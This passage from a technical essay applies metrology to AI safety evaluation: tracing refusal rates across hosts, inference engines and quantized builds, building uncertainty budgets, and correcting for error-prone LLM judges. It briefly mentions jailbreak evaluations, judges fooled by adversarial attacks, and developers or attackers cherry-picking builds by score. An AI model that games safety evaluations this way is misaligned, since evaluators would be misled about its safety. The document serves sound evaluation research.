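The equivalent for refusals would be a collection of labelled answers, including ambiguous ones, such as a reply in which the model refuses to help trick anyone but then gives a sample message. Two laboratories that label that reply differently will report different refusal rates from identical outputs, even if they control the engine carefully.

For the developer's 95%, the full set of links might be:

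| Part of the test | Reference | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer's published file | Match the hash |
| Engine and settings | One engine at a fixed version, with fixed settings | Run the same prompts on both |
| Prompts | A fixed, numbered version of the test set | Match the hash |
| Judge | Human labels | Have a fixed version of the judge label answers that people have already labelled |
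| Human labels | The agreed collection of example answers | Have the annotators label the examples |

Only the model's weights give AI evaluators an advantage over the people who look after the kilogram, because a copied file is identical to the original and doesn't get dirty or wear down. The engine is harder to standardize because no engine's way of rounding is the correct one, so evaluators would have to agree on a reference engine, as the mass committee agrees on an average. The human labels add some uncertainty, and the judge adds more (the next section covers correcting for its errors).

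When a host doesn't let outsiders see the file, they can't match the hash, so the first step in tracing a score to a reference fails unless someone compares outputs instead.

Possolo and colleagues say that only results can be traceable, not instruments, laboratories or organizations. NIST's own calibrations apply only to a particular device at the time of its test. Likewise, a "verified host" badge would have to refer to a particular result on a particular day, because the host can change its engine afterwards. Possolo and colleagues make whoever provides a result responsible for documenting the chain, and leave the user to judge whether it is good enough. JCGM adds that traceability doesn't guarantee an adequate uncertainty or an absence of mistakes. For example, a refusal rate of 60%, give or take 30 percentage points, could still be traceable.

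### Scales without a natural unit

The obvious objection is that a refusal rate can't be traced to a unit of measurement, as a mass can be traced to the kilogram. Delaborde (2024), who heads AI evaluation at France's national metrology laboratory, told the directors of the world's metrology institutes that AI has commonly accepted metrics but no units of measurement. In the slides, *Enhancing Control of Generative AI Through Metrology*, Delaborde also asks what the reference methods would be and how anyone would calibrate a software test bench. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, is more optimistic. It argues that institutes can apply their expertise in traceability to AI systems, but gives no worked example.

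A measurement can be traced to a reference even if it has no unit of its own, as hardness testing shows. A Rockwell hardness test presses a diamond cone or a hard ball into metal under two levels of force and converts the depth of the dent into a number. *Traceability of Industrial Rockwell, Brinell, Vickers and Knoop Hardness Measurements* (Low, Germak and Herrmann, 2010) points out that hardness isn't a fundamental property and can be measured only by following a defined procedure. A factory can still trace a hardness result in two ways. It can calibrate the parts of its machine (the forces, the depth gauge, the timing and the shape of the indenter) against physical units, or it can test the whole machine on a reference block, a piece of metal to which a better machine has already assigned a hardness. Most factories use blocks, because working out how each part affects the result takes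 more time and skill than they have.

The chain of blocks starts at a national institute. *Certification Report for SRM 2810a, 2811a, and 2812a* (Ahure Powell, Beauchamp and colleagues, 2026) describes how NIST certified new blocks with nominal hardnesses of 25, 45 and 63 on the Rockwell C scale. For an earlier block, NIST gave an uncertainty of ±0.16, and the diamond indenter was the largest source of that uncertainty.

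NIST says that metrologists must determine how the settings of the test cycle influence the result before they can develop a hardness definition. AI evaluators are roughly at that earlier stage. The experiments on engines, builds and temperatures in the earlier sections measure how settings influence the result, and a reference procedure for refusals would have to fix the settings that turned out to matter.

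Biologists use a material instead of a procedure. The activity of some medicines depends on effects in living tissue that nobody can express in grams or moles. The World Health Organization therefore adopts a batch of the substance as a standard after many laboratories have tested it by different methods, and assigns it an arbitrary number of International Units. According to NIBSC, a British institute for biological standards, the contents of the ampoule define the unit. IUPAC, the international chemistry union, notes that such units aren't traceable to the International System of Units, which includes the kilogram. Laboratories that calibrate against the same ampoules can still compare their results.

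A frozen open-weight model could serve the same purpose as the ampoule. Evaluators would agree on one build, have several laboratories measure its refusal rate on a fixed test to establish an agreed value, and then check whether each new laboratory or host gets that value. The definition of traceability allows this, since JCGM accepts a measurement standard as a reference.

### References that don't last

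Delaborde's question about reference values is harder to answer than the one about units. Hardness blocks and ampoules stay usable for years, but references in AI evaluation tend to become unusable quickly.

If the judge is a model on a company's servers, the company can retire it, and nobody can then repeat the judging. An open-weight judge avoids this, although someone still has to keep an old version of the inference engine running.

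Prompts become less informative with use. Once a test set is public, later models may train on it and learn to refuse those particular requests without refusing similar ones. Pharmacologists don't have this problem, because testing one ampoule doesn't make similar ones easier for other laboratories to test. Keeping the prompts secret delays the problem but makes the test harder for outsiders to check, and every test on someone else's server reveals the prompts to that host.

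Tests also saturate when good models all score close to the maximum. A saturated test can't rank models, but it can still show that a host has damaged one, because damage lowers the score. For refusals, though, near-perfect scores are a bad sign even in a host check. A model refuses the most blatant requests by such a wide margin that a small shift won't change its answers, so a test made only of those requests would miss a shift that affected borderline ones.

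Physical references drift too. The old prototype kilogram gathered up to about a microgram of dirt a year, so the rules had to specify how to wash it. Metrologists eventually replaced it, and OIML (2025) rewrote the definition of the best class of weights to match. To keep the scale consistent, metrologists compared the old and new references before relying on the new one. Ahure Powell and colleagues likewise checked their new hardness blocks against NIST's earlier certifications.

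Evaluators could do the same with archived models. Suppose they run an old and a new set of harmful prompts on ten frozen builds, and the refusal rates on the new set average 3 pp lower, with a standard deviation of 2 pp between builds. The average shift is then uncertain by $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.6$ pp. A new model's shift could differ from that average by another 2 pp or so, which makes the uncertainty of converting its score

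$$\sqrt{2^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 2.1 \text{ pp}$$

If the shifts are independent, four such replacements would double the uncertainty to about 4.2 pp. With a new test set every year, a comparison across five years of models would therefore be rather imprecise. Archiving more builds would help very little, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences in how individual models respond to the new prompts.

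### The nearest existing checks

Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight Kimi models, has built the closest thing to a calibration service for hosts. It had noticed that the same model performed differently depending on who served it, and its first tool, which Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) describes, concentrated on tool calls. The wider version came out in April 2026 with the Kimi K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust* lists six checks, with reference scores from the company's own API for three of them:

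| Check | What it tests | Official API |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-verification | Whether the host enforces the required settings | |
| OCRBench | Reading text in images, as a five-minute first check | 91.0 |
| MMMU Pro Vision | Handling of varied images | 78.8 |
| AIME2025 | Long mathematical answers, averaged over 32 runs | 98.4 |
| K2VV ToolCall | Whether the model calls tools when it should, in a valid format | |
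| SWE-Bench | Software repairs (not released to outsiders) | |

Moonshot found that misused sampling settings explained a significant portion of the odd scores users reported. Its API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 in thinking mode. This top-p limits sampling to the most probable tokens that together make up 95% of the probability. A host must pass the settings check before its benchmarks count. Enforcing these settings also helps safety evaluators, because the settings would otherwise differ between the test and real use. The full set of checks takes about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers, or 240 GPU-hours.

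This comes close to what metrologists mean by a calibration. It has a stated reference, a mostly public procedure, and values to compare with. But the table of reference scores gives no uncertainties, so a host that scores 97.5 on AIME2025 can't tell from the table whether that counts as a failure. The official API is also a live service that Moonshot can change, and JCGM requires a reference to include the time it was used. The faults in Anthropic's service in 2025 show why a developer's own servers need checking too.

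MLPerf Inference, a benchmark on which hardware companies compete for speed, sets a tolerance for lost accuracy. Its closed division lets companies quantize a model but not retrain it, and the result must keep at least 99% of the reference model's accuracy, or 99.9% in stricter versions of some tests. For ResNet-50, an image classifier with a reference accuracy of 76.46%, the 99% rule sets a floor of about 75.7%. The same rule would be looser than it sounds if applied to refusals. A refusal rate of 95% could fall to 94.05%. The share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse would then rise from 5% to 5.95%, an increase of almost a fifth.

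An API identity test asks a more basic question, whether a host is serving the model it advertises. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat this as a comparison of two samples. The auditor collects several answers to each prompt from the reference weights and from the host, and measures how similar the answers are to one another. If $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference, $z$ and $z'$ are answers from the host, and $k$ is the similarity of two answers, the distance between the two sources is

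$$\mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}[k(z,z')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(y,z)]$$

The measured difference is zero when both sources produce answers with the same probabilities. To find out how large it can get by chance, the auditor repeatedly shuffles which answers belong to which source and recalculates it. With about ten answers per prompt, the best test caught a typical distortion, such as quantization, 77% of the time. When it was applied to 31 endpoints serving Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights. Some of the other 20 may also have differed, since the test misses a substantial share of changes.

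Joint testing exercises come closest to the comparisons that support the kilogram. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes tested the same model, Llama 3.1 405B, on academic knowledge, hallucinations and multilingual ability. In a larger exercise in 2025 that did cover safety, institutes from several countries tested two open-weight models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in five categories of harm and both human and model judges. But the human reviewers worked in different languages, so a difference between two results could come from either the language or the reviewers. A metrologist would also want every institute to run the same prompts in the same language on its own equipment, which would show how much a refusal rate depends on who measures it.

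### What a passing score leaves open

Apart from the 2025 exercise, these checks mostly compare capability, but they also help rule out faults that could affect refusals. A host that matches Moonshot's scores on long mathematics and tool calls probably has the right weights, a working template and no serious cache bug.

It still doesn't carry the 95% over to the new host. Kadadekar's builds that kept their quality scores while refusing far less often could have passed a check of this kind. The host may also add a system prompt or a filter that has no effect on a mathematics problem. Identity tests have the same gap if the auditor sends only harmless prompts, because a filter that reacts to harmful requests would leave all those answers unchanged. (This gap is easy to close, by adding harmful prompts to the test.)

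Low and colleagues explain that a hardness testing machine that gives the right value on one reference block may be wrong on another material or at another hardness. Errors can also offset each other, so that a machine passes although some of its parts are outside their limits. Similarly, a host's 4-bit build might refuse less often while its filter blocks more requests, and the total could still be exactly 95%. A customer who then switched off the filter would get a model that refuses less often, and the earlier test would not have shown this.

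A comparison that could carry a safety score from the developer's setup to a host would need roughly the following:

- A written measurand, with the hash of the weights and the versions of the reference engine, the template, the prompts and the judge.
- Blatant harmful requests, borderline ones and harmless ones that look harmful, with some of each kept private.
- Several runs of each prompt on both systems over the same few days, at the sampling settings that users get, with any filter on and, where the host allows it, off.
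- A null comparison, in which the reference setup runs twice on different machines.
- The same judge for both systems, with people checking a sample of its verdicts without knowing which system wrote the answer.
- The difference in refusal rates with its uncertainty, and a date after which someone has to repeat the comparison.

Suppose the developer measures a refusal rate of 95.0% with a standard uncertainty of 0.5 pp, and the comparison shows that the host's refusal rate is 2.0 pp lower, with an uncertainty of 0.6 pp. If the two errors are independent, the host's rate is 93.0%, with an uncertainty of $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.6^2} \approx 0.8$ pp. This chain lets the developer collect a large set of prompts and careful human labels once, while each host runs the shorter comparison instead of the full test.

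Computing costs shouldn't be much of an obstacle. AIME2025 has 30 problems, so 32 runs produce 960 answers of up to 98,304 tokens each, or as many as 94 million tokens. With 1,000 prompts, five runs each and a generous 2,000 tokens per answer, a refusal comparison would take 10 million tokens per system, and the human labels would probably cost more than the GPUs.

The chain would end at the host's version of the model. The phone app adds its own instructions, tools and scaffold, and these can change refusals in ways that vary from one request to the next. Testing the finished app is probably easier than calibrating it.

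## Uncertainty budgets for safety scores

Someone who can't test the finished app still has to decide how far to trust a score from another setup. Laboratories handle this with an uncertainty budget, a table that lists every known source of uncertainty in a result, estimates the size of each and combines them. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), known as the GUM, sets out the method, which only partly transfers to safety scores. A budget is useful for showing which missing detail matters most, but the final ± figure depends on assumptions that AI evaluators often can't defend.

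### How the GUM combines uncertainties

A budget starts from a measurement model, an equation $Y = f(X_1, \dots, X_N)$ that gives the measurand $Y$ in terms of everything that affects the result. Each input gets a standard uncertainty, which is its uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. Metrologists call the evaluation of that uncertainty Type A if it uses the statistics of repeated observations, and Type B if it uses anything else, such as a manufacturer's specification or general experience.

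One of the GUM's examples combines Type A and Type B uncertainties. Repeated readings of a voltage average 0.928571 V, and their scatter gives that average a standard uncertainty of 12 microvolts (Type A). The voltmeter's specification also allows an error of up to 15 microvolts in either direction. The metrologist doesn't know where in this 30-microvolt range the error lies, so treats every value in it as equally likely. A uniform distribution of width $w$ has a standard deviation of $w/\sqrt{12}$, which here is 8.7 microvolts (Type B). The combined standard uncertainty is $\sqrt{12^2 + 8.7^2} \approx 15$ microvolts.

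The general formula is

$$u_c^2 = \sum_i c_i^2 u_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} c_i c_j u_i u_j r_{ij}$$

Here $u_i$ is the standard uncertainty of input $i$, and $c_i$ is its sensitivity coefficient, the change in the result per unit change in that input ($\partial f/\partial x_i$). The correlation between the errors in inputs $i$ and $j$ is $r_{ij}$. If all the errors are independent, the second sum, which contains the covariances, is zero.

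Ignoring the correlation between errors can make a result look much too certain. In another of the GUM's examples, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors against the same standard, which has an uncertainty of 0.1 ohm, and connects them in series. Any error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction, so the total is uncertain by 1 ohm. Treating the errors as independent would give 0.32 ohm. An evaluator who averages scores for ten categories of harm has the same problem if one judge scored them all, because averaging won't remove an error that the judge makes in every category.

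Finally, the metrologist multiplies $u_c$ by a coverage factor $k$, usually between 2 and 3. With $k = 2$, the interval should contain the true value about 95% of the time if the errors roughly follow a bell curve.

According to JCGM, Type B evaluations can be as reliable as Type A evaluations based on few observations. A Type A standard uncertainty calculated from ten readings is itself uncertain by about 24%.

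### A budget for one score

Suppose an evaluation reports that a model complied with 30% of 400 jailbreak prompts, but names neither the engine nor the 4-bit build. A reader wants to know how often the same model would comply in an app that uses some common engine and some 4-bit build. A simple measurement model is

$$Y = q + \delta_{\text{engine}} + \delta_{\text{build}}$$

where $q$ is the reported rate and each $\delta$ is an unknown shift between the tested setup and the app. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, writes benchmark scores in a similar way, as a function of the model, the benchmark version, the prompting protocol, the computing budget and the judge, plus an error. Costa uses that equation only to keep track of assumptions and doesn't estimate its terms. A budget has to put a number on each one.

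The numbers below are illustrative and shouldn't serve as standard values. The ranges come from the engine and quantization experiments in earlier sections, and every sensitivity coefficient is 1.

| Source | Evaluation | Standard uncertainty | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of prompts | Type A: $\sqrt{0.3 \times 0.7/400}$ | 2.3 pp | 15% |
| Unknown engine | Type B: range of 8.9 pp, divided by $\sqrt{12}$ | 2.6 pp | 19% |
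| Unknown 4-bit build | Type B: range of 16.5 pp (from −10.3 to +6.2), divided by $\sqrt{12}$ | 4.8 pp | 66% |
| Combined | Root sum of squares | 5.9 pp | 100% |

With $k = 2$, the result is 30% ± 12 pp. An evaluator who counted only the choice of prompts would report ±4.6 pp.

As the last column shows, testing 40,000 prompts instead of 400 would reduce the uncertainty only from ±12 pp to ±11 pp. Adding a line of text that names the build would reduce it to about ±7 pp, and naming the engine in the same line would reduce it to ±4.6 pp.

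It also narrows the claim, because "30% ± 4.6 pp" describes one build on one engine. Readers get the full benefit if their app uses that build and engine, but almost none if it uses different ones, because the other two terms then have to be added back to the uncertainty budget.

The engine term may be too small because it assumes the tested engine is in the middle of the range. If the tested engine and the app's engine could each be anywhere in the range, the difference between them has a standard uncertainty of $8.9/\sqrt{6} \approx 3.6$ pp. The midpoint of the build range is about −2 pp, not zero. JCGM suggests that it may be appropriate to correct for such an asymmetry, which would move the estimate to 28%. Correcting for it here would probably be a mistake, because the two ends of the range come from different models in different tests, so the midpoint doesn't estimate anything.

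### Correcting for the judge

The budget so far treats the judge's verdicts as correct. JCGM advises correcting a known systematic error instead of widening the uncertainty to cover it. An evaluator can make this correction if people have labelled a sample of the answers.

Let $p$ be the true compliance rate. The judge's sensitivity $s$ is the share of compliant answers that it flags (this has nothing to do with sensitivity coefficients), and its specificity $t$ is the share of other answers that it correctly passes. The judge flags a share $ps$ of all answers correctly and a share $(1-p)(1-t)$ wrongly, so the observed rate is

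$$q = ps + (1-p)(1-t) = p\,(s + t - 1) + 1 - t$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

Epidemiologists have long used this formula, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language-model judges.

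With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97, an observed rate of 30% gives a corrected rate of $0.27/0.77 \approx 35\%$. As a check, if 140 of the 400 answers are compliant, the judge correctly flags 112 of them and wrongly flags about 8 of the other 260, for a total of 120, or 30%.

The correction removes a bias of 5 pp but adds uncertainty. Dividing by 0.77 enlarges the sampling error, and the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Suppose they come from 100 compliant and 100 other answers that people labelled. The sensitivity coefficients are $1/0.77$ for the observed rate, $-p/0.77$ for the judge's sensitivity and $(1-p)/0.77$ for its specificity, and the budget becomes:

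| Input | Standard uncertainty | Sensitivity coefficient | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate (30%) | 2.3 pp | 1.30 | 3.0 pp |
| Judge's sensitivity (80%) | 4.0 pp | −0.46 | 1.8 pp |
| Judge's specificity (97%) | 1.7 pp | 0.84 | 1.4 pp |
| Unknown engine | 2.6 pp | 1 | 2.6 pp |
| Unknown build | 4.8 pp | 1 | 4.8 pp |
| Combined | | | 6.6 pp |

The result is 35% ± 13 pp, or 35% ± 7.5 pp if the evaluator names the engine and build and the reader uses the same ones. (Leaving the last two inputs unchanged is a simplification, because judges with errors of their own also produced those ranges.)

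Simulation can replace the derivatives in calculating the uncertainty. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which concerns peer review and not safety, applies the same correction to a judge with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. It redraws the data and both error rates at random 10,000 times, applies the formula each time and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval, which therefore already includes the uncertainty from the judge's errors.

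When $s + t - 1$ is small, dividing by it makes the corrected rate unstable. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the division. In the version that Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(q - q_h)$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the compliance rate according to people in the labelled sample, $q_h$ is the judge's rate in that same sample, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. Suppose people find 33% compliance in the sample and the judge finds 28%. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is 33 + (30 − 28) = 35%. With $\lambda = 0$, it ignores the judge and stays at 33%. In Fiedler's simulations PPI held up much better than the other correction when the judge was poor, but it needs human labels for each model under test.

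### How wrong judges are in safety tests

Real judges vary far more than the one in this example. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared four of them with the majority verdict of human labellers on 596 outputs. Its precision, recall and accuracy figures imply the following:

| Judge | Harmful answers flagged | Harmless answers passed | Attack success rate according to the judge |
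|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 84% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 87% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 99% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 99% | 3% |

Human raters put the rate at 45%. Choosing a different judge could move the score by 50 pp without changing the outputs, more than any of the engines or most of the builds could move it. For the last judge, $s + t - 1$ is about 0.05, so correcting for its errors would multiply the sampling error by almost 20 and leave the estimate too imprecise to use.

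These are small judges, and larger or better-chosen ones usually agree with people around 90% of the time. But the agreement rate doesn't show whether a judge overstates or understates harm. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 replies but understated harm, since 13 of its 14 errors were harmful replies that it passed as safe. The judge in *SARSteer* (2025) agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 replies but overstated harm, with 43 false alarms and only three misses.

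*Curriculum Learning* describes its harmful response rates as mild underestimates, which may be too optimistic. In a sample of 100 replies that the judge had flagged and 100 that it had passed, 99 of the flagged replies and 13 of the passed ones were harmful. If the same shares held in a test where the judge flagged 10% of replies, the true rate would be 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.13 ≈ 22%, more than twice the reported rate.

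A judge can also fail to return a verdict. *UDHRBench* (2026), a human rights benchmark, found that one judge's safety filter disproportionately blocked it from assessing the misaligned answers. Dropping those cases would make a model look safer than it is. Three other judges erred mostly by missing violations. For one of them, Fanar, misses outnumbered false alarms by 14 to 1 or 20 to 1, depending on the prompt. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt reduced the ratio to about 5 to 1, so an evaluator has to calibrate the judge's prompt too.

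A judge's error rate can change with the configuration, which is the most serious finding for comparisons between configurations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) had a person check the verdicts of one judge, Claude Sonnet 3.5, on 855 pairs of replies from agents with and without a memory of earlier sessions. The judge wrongly flagged 35 of 772 safe replies without memory (4.5%) and 112 of 678 with memory (16.5%). Memory raised the violation rate from 13.3% to 33.6% by the judge's count, and from 9.7% to 20.7% by the human count. Memory did make the agents less safe, but the judge nearly doubled the apparent effect, and applying the same correction to both configurations wouldn't have fixed this.

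Fiedler found that on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, the judge Mistral Large had an $s + t - 1$ of 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. In one comparison, a correction calibrated on only one of the two models but applied to both produced a confident result in the wrong direction. No evidence suggests that safety judges avoid this problem.

Attacks make judges less reliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified samples to audit judges under adversarial test conditions and found them on average only slightly better than a coin flip. An attack that changes the style of an answer gives the judge text unlike the text it was validated on. If a tester also tries many attacks and keeps those with the highest scores, some of them will have fooled the judge rather than the model.

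High agreement doesn't make it safe to skip the correction either. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) simulated studies that ran significance tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, false positives were most common when the judge and the humans agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because an accurate judge adds little noise, so a small but consistent bias looks statistically significant. Arawjo's software corrects common tests with PPI but does not apply the correction with fewer than 15 human labels.

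### Where the assumptions fail

The build term is the largest in the budget and the hardest to justify. JCGM allows a uniform distribution when the chance of a value outside the range is essentially zero. Kaya's shifts of −10.3 and +6.2 pp don't meet that condition, since one GPTQ build in Kadadekar's audit refused 68 pp less often than its original. The engine range comes from one 7-billion-weight model, and Llama 3.1 8B resisted the same prompts on every engine. So 8.9 pp is far too wide for one of the models tested, and nobody knows whether it is wide enough for a frontier model.

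The direction of the shift also depends on the model, as Kaya's two opposite shifts show, so there is no typical shift to correct for. For any particular app, though, the shift is fixed. The ±12 pp describes the reader's uncertainty about that shift and doesn't mean that the app's compliance rate will vary between 18% and 42%.

Using the uniform distribution also assumes that nobody chose the configuration for its score. Suppose a developer tries ten builds whose true compliance rates are drawn uniformly from a 16.5 pp range, and publishes the one that complies least. On average, that build's rate will be almost 7 pp below the middle of the range. An attacker who can choose the build will pick the one that complies most. Instead of a standard deviation, a reader who suspects selection should ask for all the results, and a reader worried about attackers should use the upper bound.

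Near 0% and 100%, a fixed margin of error can give impossible limits. Adding ±12 pp to the developer's refusal rate of 95% gives an upper limit of 107%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) criticizes the usual bell-curve interval for sampling error on similar grounds. If a model complies with none of 100 prompts, that interval has zero width, as though the rate were certainly zero. The paper recommends the Wilson interval or simple Bayesian intervals instead. In this case, the Wilson interval runs from 0% to 3.7%. In the paper's simulations with 100 questions and true rates ranging from 0% to 100%, the usual 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

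One remedy for the configuration terms is to work in log-odds, $\log[p/(1-p)]$, which have no upper or lower limit. Kaya's two shifts become about −0.43 and +0.37. Applied to a compliance rate of 5%, they give a range of 3.3% to 7.1%, whereas the percentage-point shifts would give −5.3% to 11.2%. The log-odds range is more sensible, but it assumes that a build shifts the log-odds by the same amount at every compliance rate, which is untested.

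Even the Type A term can be too small. The 2.3 pp figure holds only if the 400 prompts are independent, but jailbreak collections often contain the same request in several disguises. If the 400 prompts were 40 requests in ten disguises each, with a correlation of 0.3 between verdicts on the same request, the variance would be $1 + 9 \times 0.3 = 3.7$ times as large and the standard uncertainty about 4.4 pp. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn and Gray) corrects for this by grouping prompts with similar meanings and modelling the groups, and applies the method to tests of adversarial robustness.

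### An unknown build as a category

A more basic objection is that a build isn't a quantity. GPTQ and AWQ have no order and no values between them, so a derivative with respect to "build" makes no sense. Metrologists call such a characteristic a nominal property, and the GUM's rules cover only quantities. To fill this gap, Bilson, Cox and colleagues (2025) propose, in *A metrological framework for uncertainty evaluation in machine learning classification models*, giving each category a probability and carrying the whole set of probabilities through the calculation.

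Let $\pi_k$ be the probability that the app uses build $k$, $\mu_k$ the compliance rate measured for that build and $\sigma_k$ the uncertainty of that rate. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \sum_k \pi_k \mu_k, \qquad \mathrm{Var}[Y] = \sum_k \pi_k \sigma_k^2 + \sum_k \pi_k\,(\mu_k - \mathbb{E}[Y])^2$$

The first sum in the variance is the average uncertainty within builds, and the second is the spread between builds. Bilson and colleagues apply their framework to land-cover maps and heart-rhythm detection, but the formula also works for unknown builds.

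In Kaya's free-start test of Llama-3.2-3B, the default build complied with 34.8% of prompts, the GPTQ build with 39.8% and the AWQ build with 46.0%. If a reader gives these builds probabilities of 50%, 20% and 30%, the expected compliance rate is 39.2%. The uncertainty within builds is about 2.4 pp and the spread between them is 4.9 pp. Together they give a combined uncertainty of 5.4 pp, or ±11 pp with $k = 2$.

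This budget is hardly narrower than the first, but it is easier to defend, because every rate comes from a build that someone tested on the model in question, and anyone who disagrees with the probabilities can change them. If the reader learns that the app uses the AWQ build, the estimate becomes 46% ± 5 pp. The weak point is that the formula implicitly assigns zero probability to any build that isn't on the list.

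The same framework applies to the judge's verdicts, since "complied" and "refused" are categories too. A judge could return "75% likely to have complied" instead of a label, and the evaluator could average those probabilities. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. In the land-cover example, a classifier trained on data from 2020 mislabelled 1.2% of pixels from that year and 5.7% from 2021, and its probabilities also became much less accurate. A judge checked against last year's attacks could deteriorate in the same way on newer ones.

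Metrologists haven't settled how to treat nominal properties. JCGM's 2023 draft vocabulary includes them in metrology but still reserves the word "measurement" for quantities. Bilson and colleagues present their framework as a possible extension of the GUM.

### Separate results, hierarchical models and bounds

The safest alternative to a combined figure is a separate result for each configuration. JCGM notes that a laboratory could evaluate an uncertainty by statistics alone if it varied everything that affects the result, but that limited time and resources rarely allow this. It is often feasible for a small open-weight model, since testing six engines and ten builds on 400 prompts requires only 24,000 answers. Readers can then look up their own configuration in the resulting table, provided it was tested.

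A hierarchical model can use such a table to estimate how much an untested configuration might differ. For model $m$ in configuration $c$, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{p_{mc}}{1-p_{mc}} = a_m + b_c + g_{mc}$$

Here $a_m$ is the model's general tendency to comply, $b_c$ is the configuration's average effect across models, and $g_{mc}$ is the effect specific to that pairing of model and configuration. The analyst treats the $b$ and $g$ values as draws from two bell curves and estimates the width of each from the data. If the same configuration raises compliance in some models and lowers it in others, the curve for $g$ will be wide and the one for $b$ narrow. In that case, results from other models would be a poor guide to a deployer's own model.

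These models also use partial pooling, which *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes as balancing information from individual units with information shared across groups. Suppose the true rates of a model's builds average 30% with a standard deviation of 4 pp, and a new build complies with 40 of 100 prompts. The sampling error of that 40% is 4.9 pp. A simple pooled estimate weights the new result by

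$$\frac{4^2}{4^2 + 4.9^2} \approx 0.4$$

and so arrives at 30 + 0.4 × 10 = 34%. This is a good estimate if the new build resembles the others, because an unusually high score on 100 prompts is often partly luck. It is a dangerous one if the conversion went badly wrong, since pooling then makes a bad build look more ordinary. The evaluator should run more prompts on any such outlier before trusting the pooled figure.

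*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK's AI Security Institute, already provides software for evaluations with nested data, such as repeated runs within tasks within domains. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* found that methods that ignored the nesting gave biased estimates and could suggest differences between AI models that didn't exist. Its hierarchical models gave the most stable results on a benchmark for agents. The mixed models that NIST recommends for benchmark questions belong to the same family. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) comes closest to the problem here, because it treats configurations such as prompt templates as the sampled items and estimates, on a small budget, how much performance varies between them.

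None of this helps much with only two or three configurations, because the data barely constrain the width of the curves and the analyst's starting assumptions largely determine the answer. Gringras's $G$ coefficient had an interval from 0 to 0.879 for a similar reason, since it was estimated from too few models.

With so little data, it is more honest to report bounds than a standard deviation. Adding the ends of the two ranges in the first budget gives a compliance rate between about 15% and 41%, not counting sampling and judge error. These bounds have no probability attached, and they hold only if the shifts are additive and the ranges cover the reader's model, engine and build. An evaluator who reports them should therefore list the tested configurations next to them.

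## Comparing scores from different configurations

Suppose a developer reports a refusal rate of 95% for a model, and a host measures 91%. Calling the two figures "comparable" could mean that it makes sense to compare them or that they roughly agree. Metrologists use separate terms for these meanings. Under JCGM's definition of *metrological comparability of measurement results*, results are comparable if they concern the same kind of quantity and are traceable to the same reference. The distances from the Earth to the Moon and from Paris to London are comparable because both can be traced to the metre, though the first is about a thousand times the second.

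Compatible results agree within their uncertainty. According to IUPAC's *metrological compatibility of measurement results* (2021), two results $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the same measurand are compatible if

$$|x_1 - x_2| < k\,u(x_1 - x_2), \qquad u^2(x_1 - x_2) = u_1^2 + u_2^2 - 2r\,u_1 u_2$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are their standard uncertainties, $r$ is the correlation between their errors and $k$ is a chosen multiple, often 2. If two results fail this test, either someone made a mistake (perhaps by understating an uncertainty) or the quantity itself changed. An evaluator comparing two configurations wants to know whether the quantity changed.

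Refusal rates of 95% and 94% aren't comparable if they come from different judges, so their closeness means little. Strictly speaking, hardly any safety scores are comparable, because evaluators haven't agreed on a common reference. Scores from the same protocol are comparable in a looser sense, which is enough for most decisions.

### The number laboratories use

Calibration laboratories often check their results against a reference value with the $E_n$ score, as Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* explains:

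$$E_n = \frac{x_{\text{lab}} - x_{\text{ref}}}{\sqrt{U_{\text{lab}}^2 + U_{\text{ref}}^2}}$$

Each $U$ is an expanded uncertainty, the ± figure for roughly 95% confidence. A laboratory passes if $E_n$ is between −1 and 1. If the developer reports 95% ± 1 pp and the host reports 91% ± 3 pp, $E_n = -4/\sqrt{10} \approx -1.3$ and the host fails. If the host had used fewer prompts and reported 91% ± 6 pp, $E_n$ would be about −0.7 and the host would pass. NIST's *OWM PT Report Supplement* (2019) gives a similar example, in which two laboratories report the same value and only the one with the smaller uncertainty fails.

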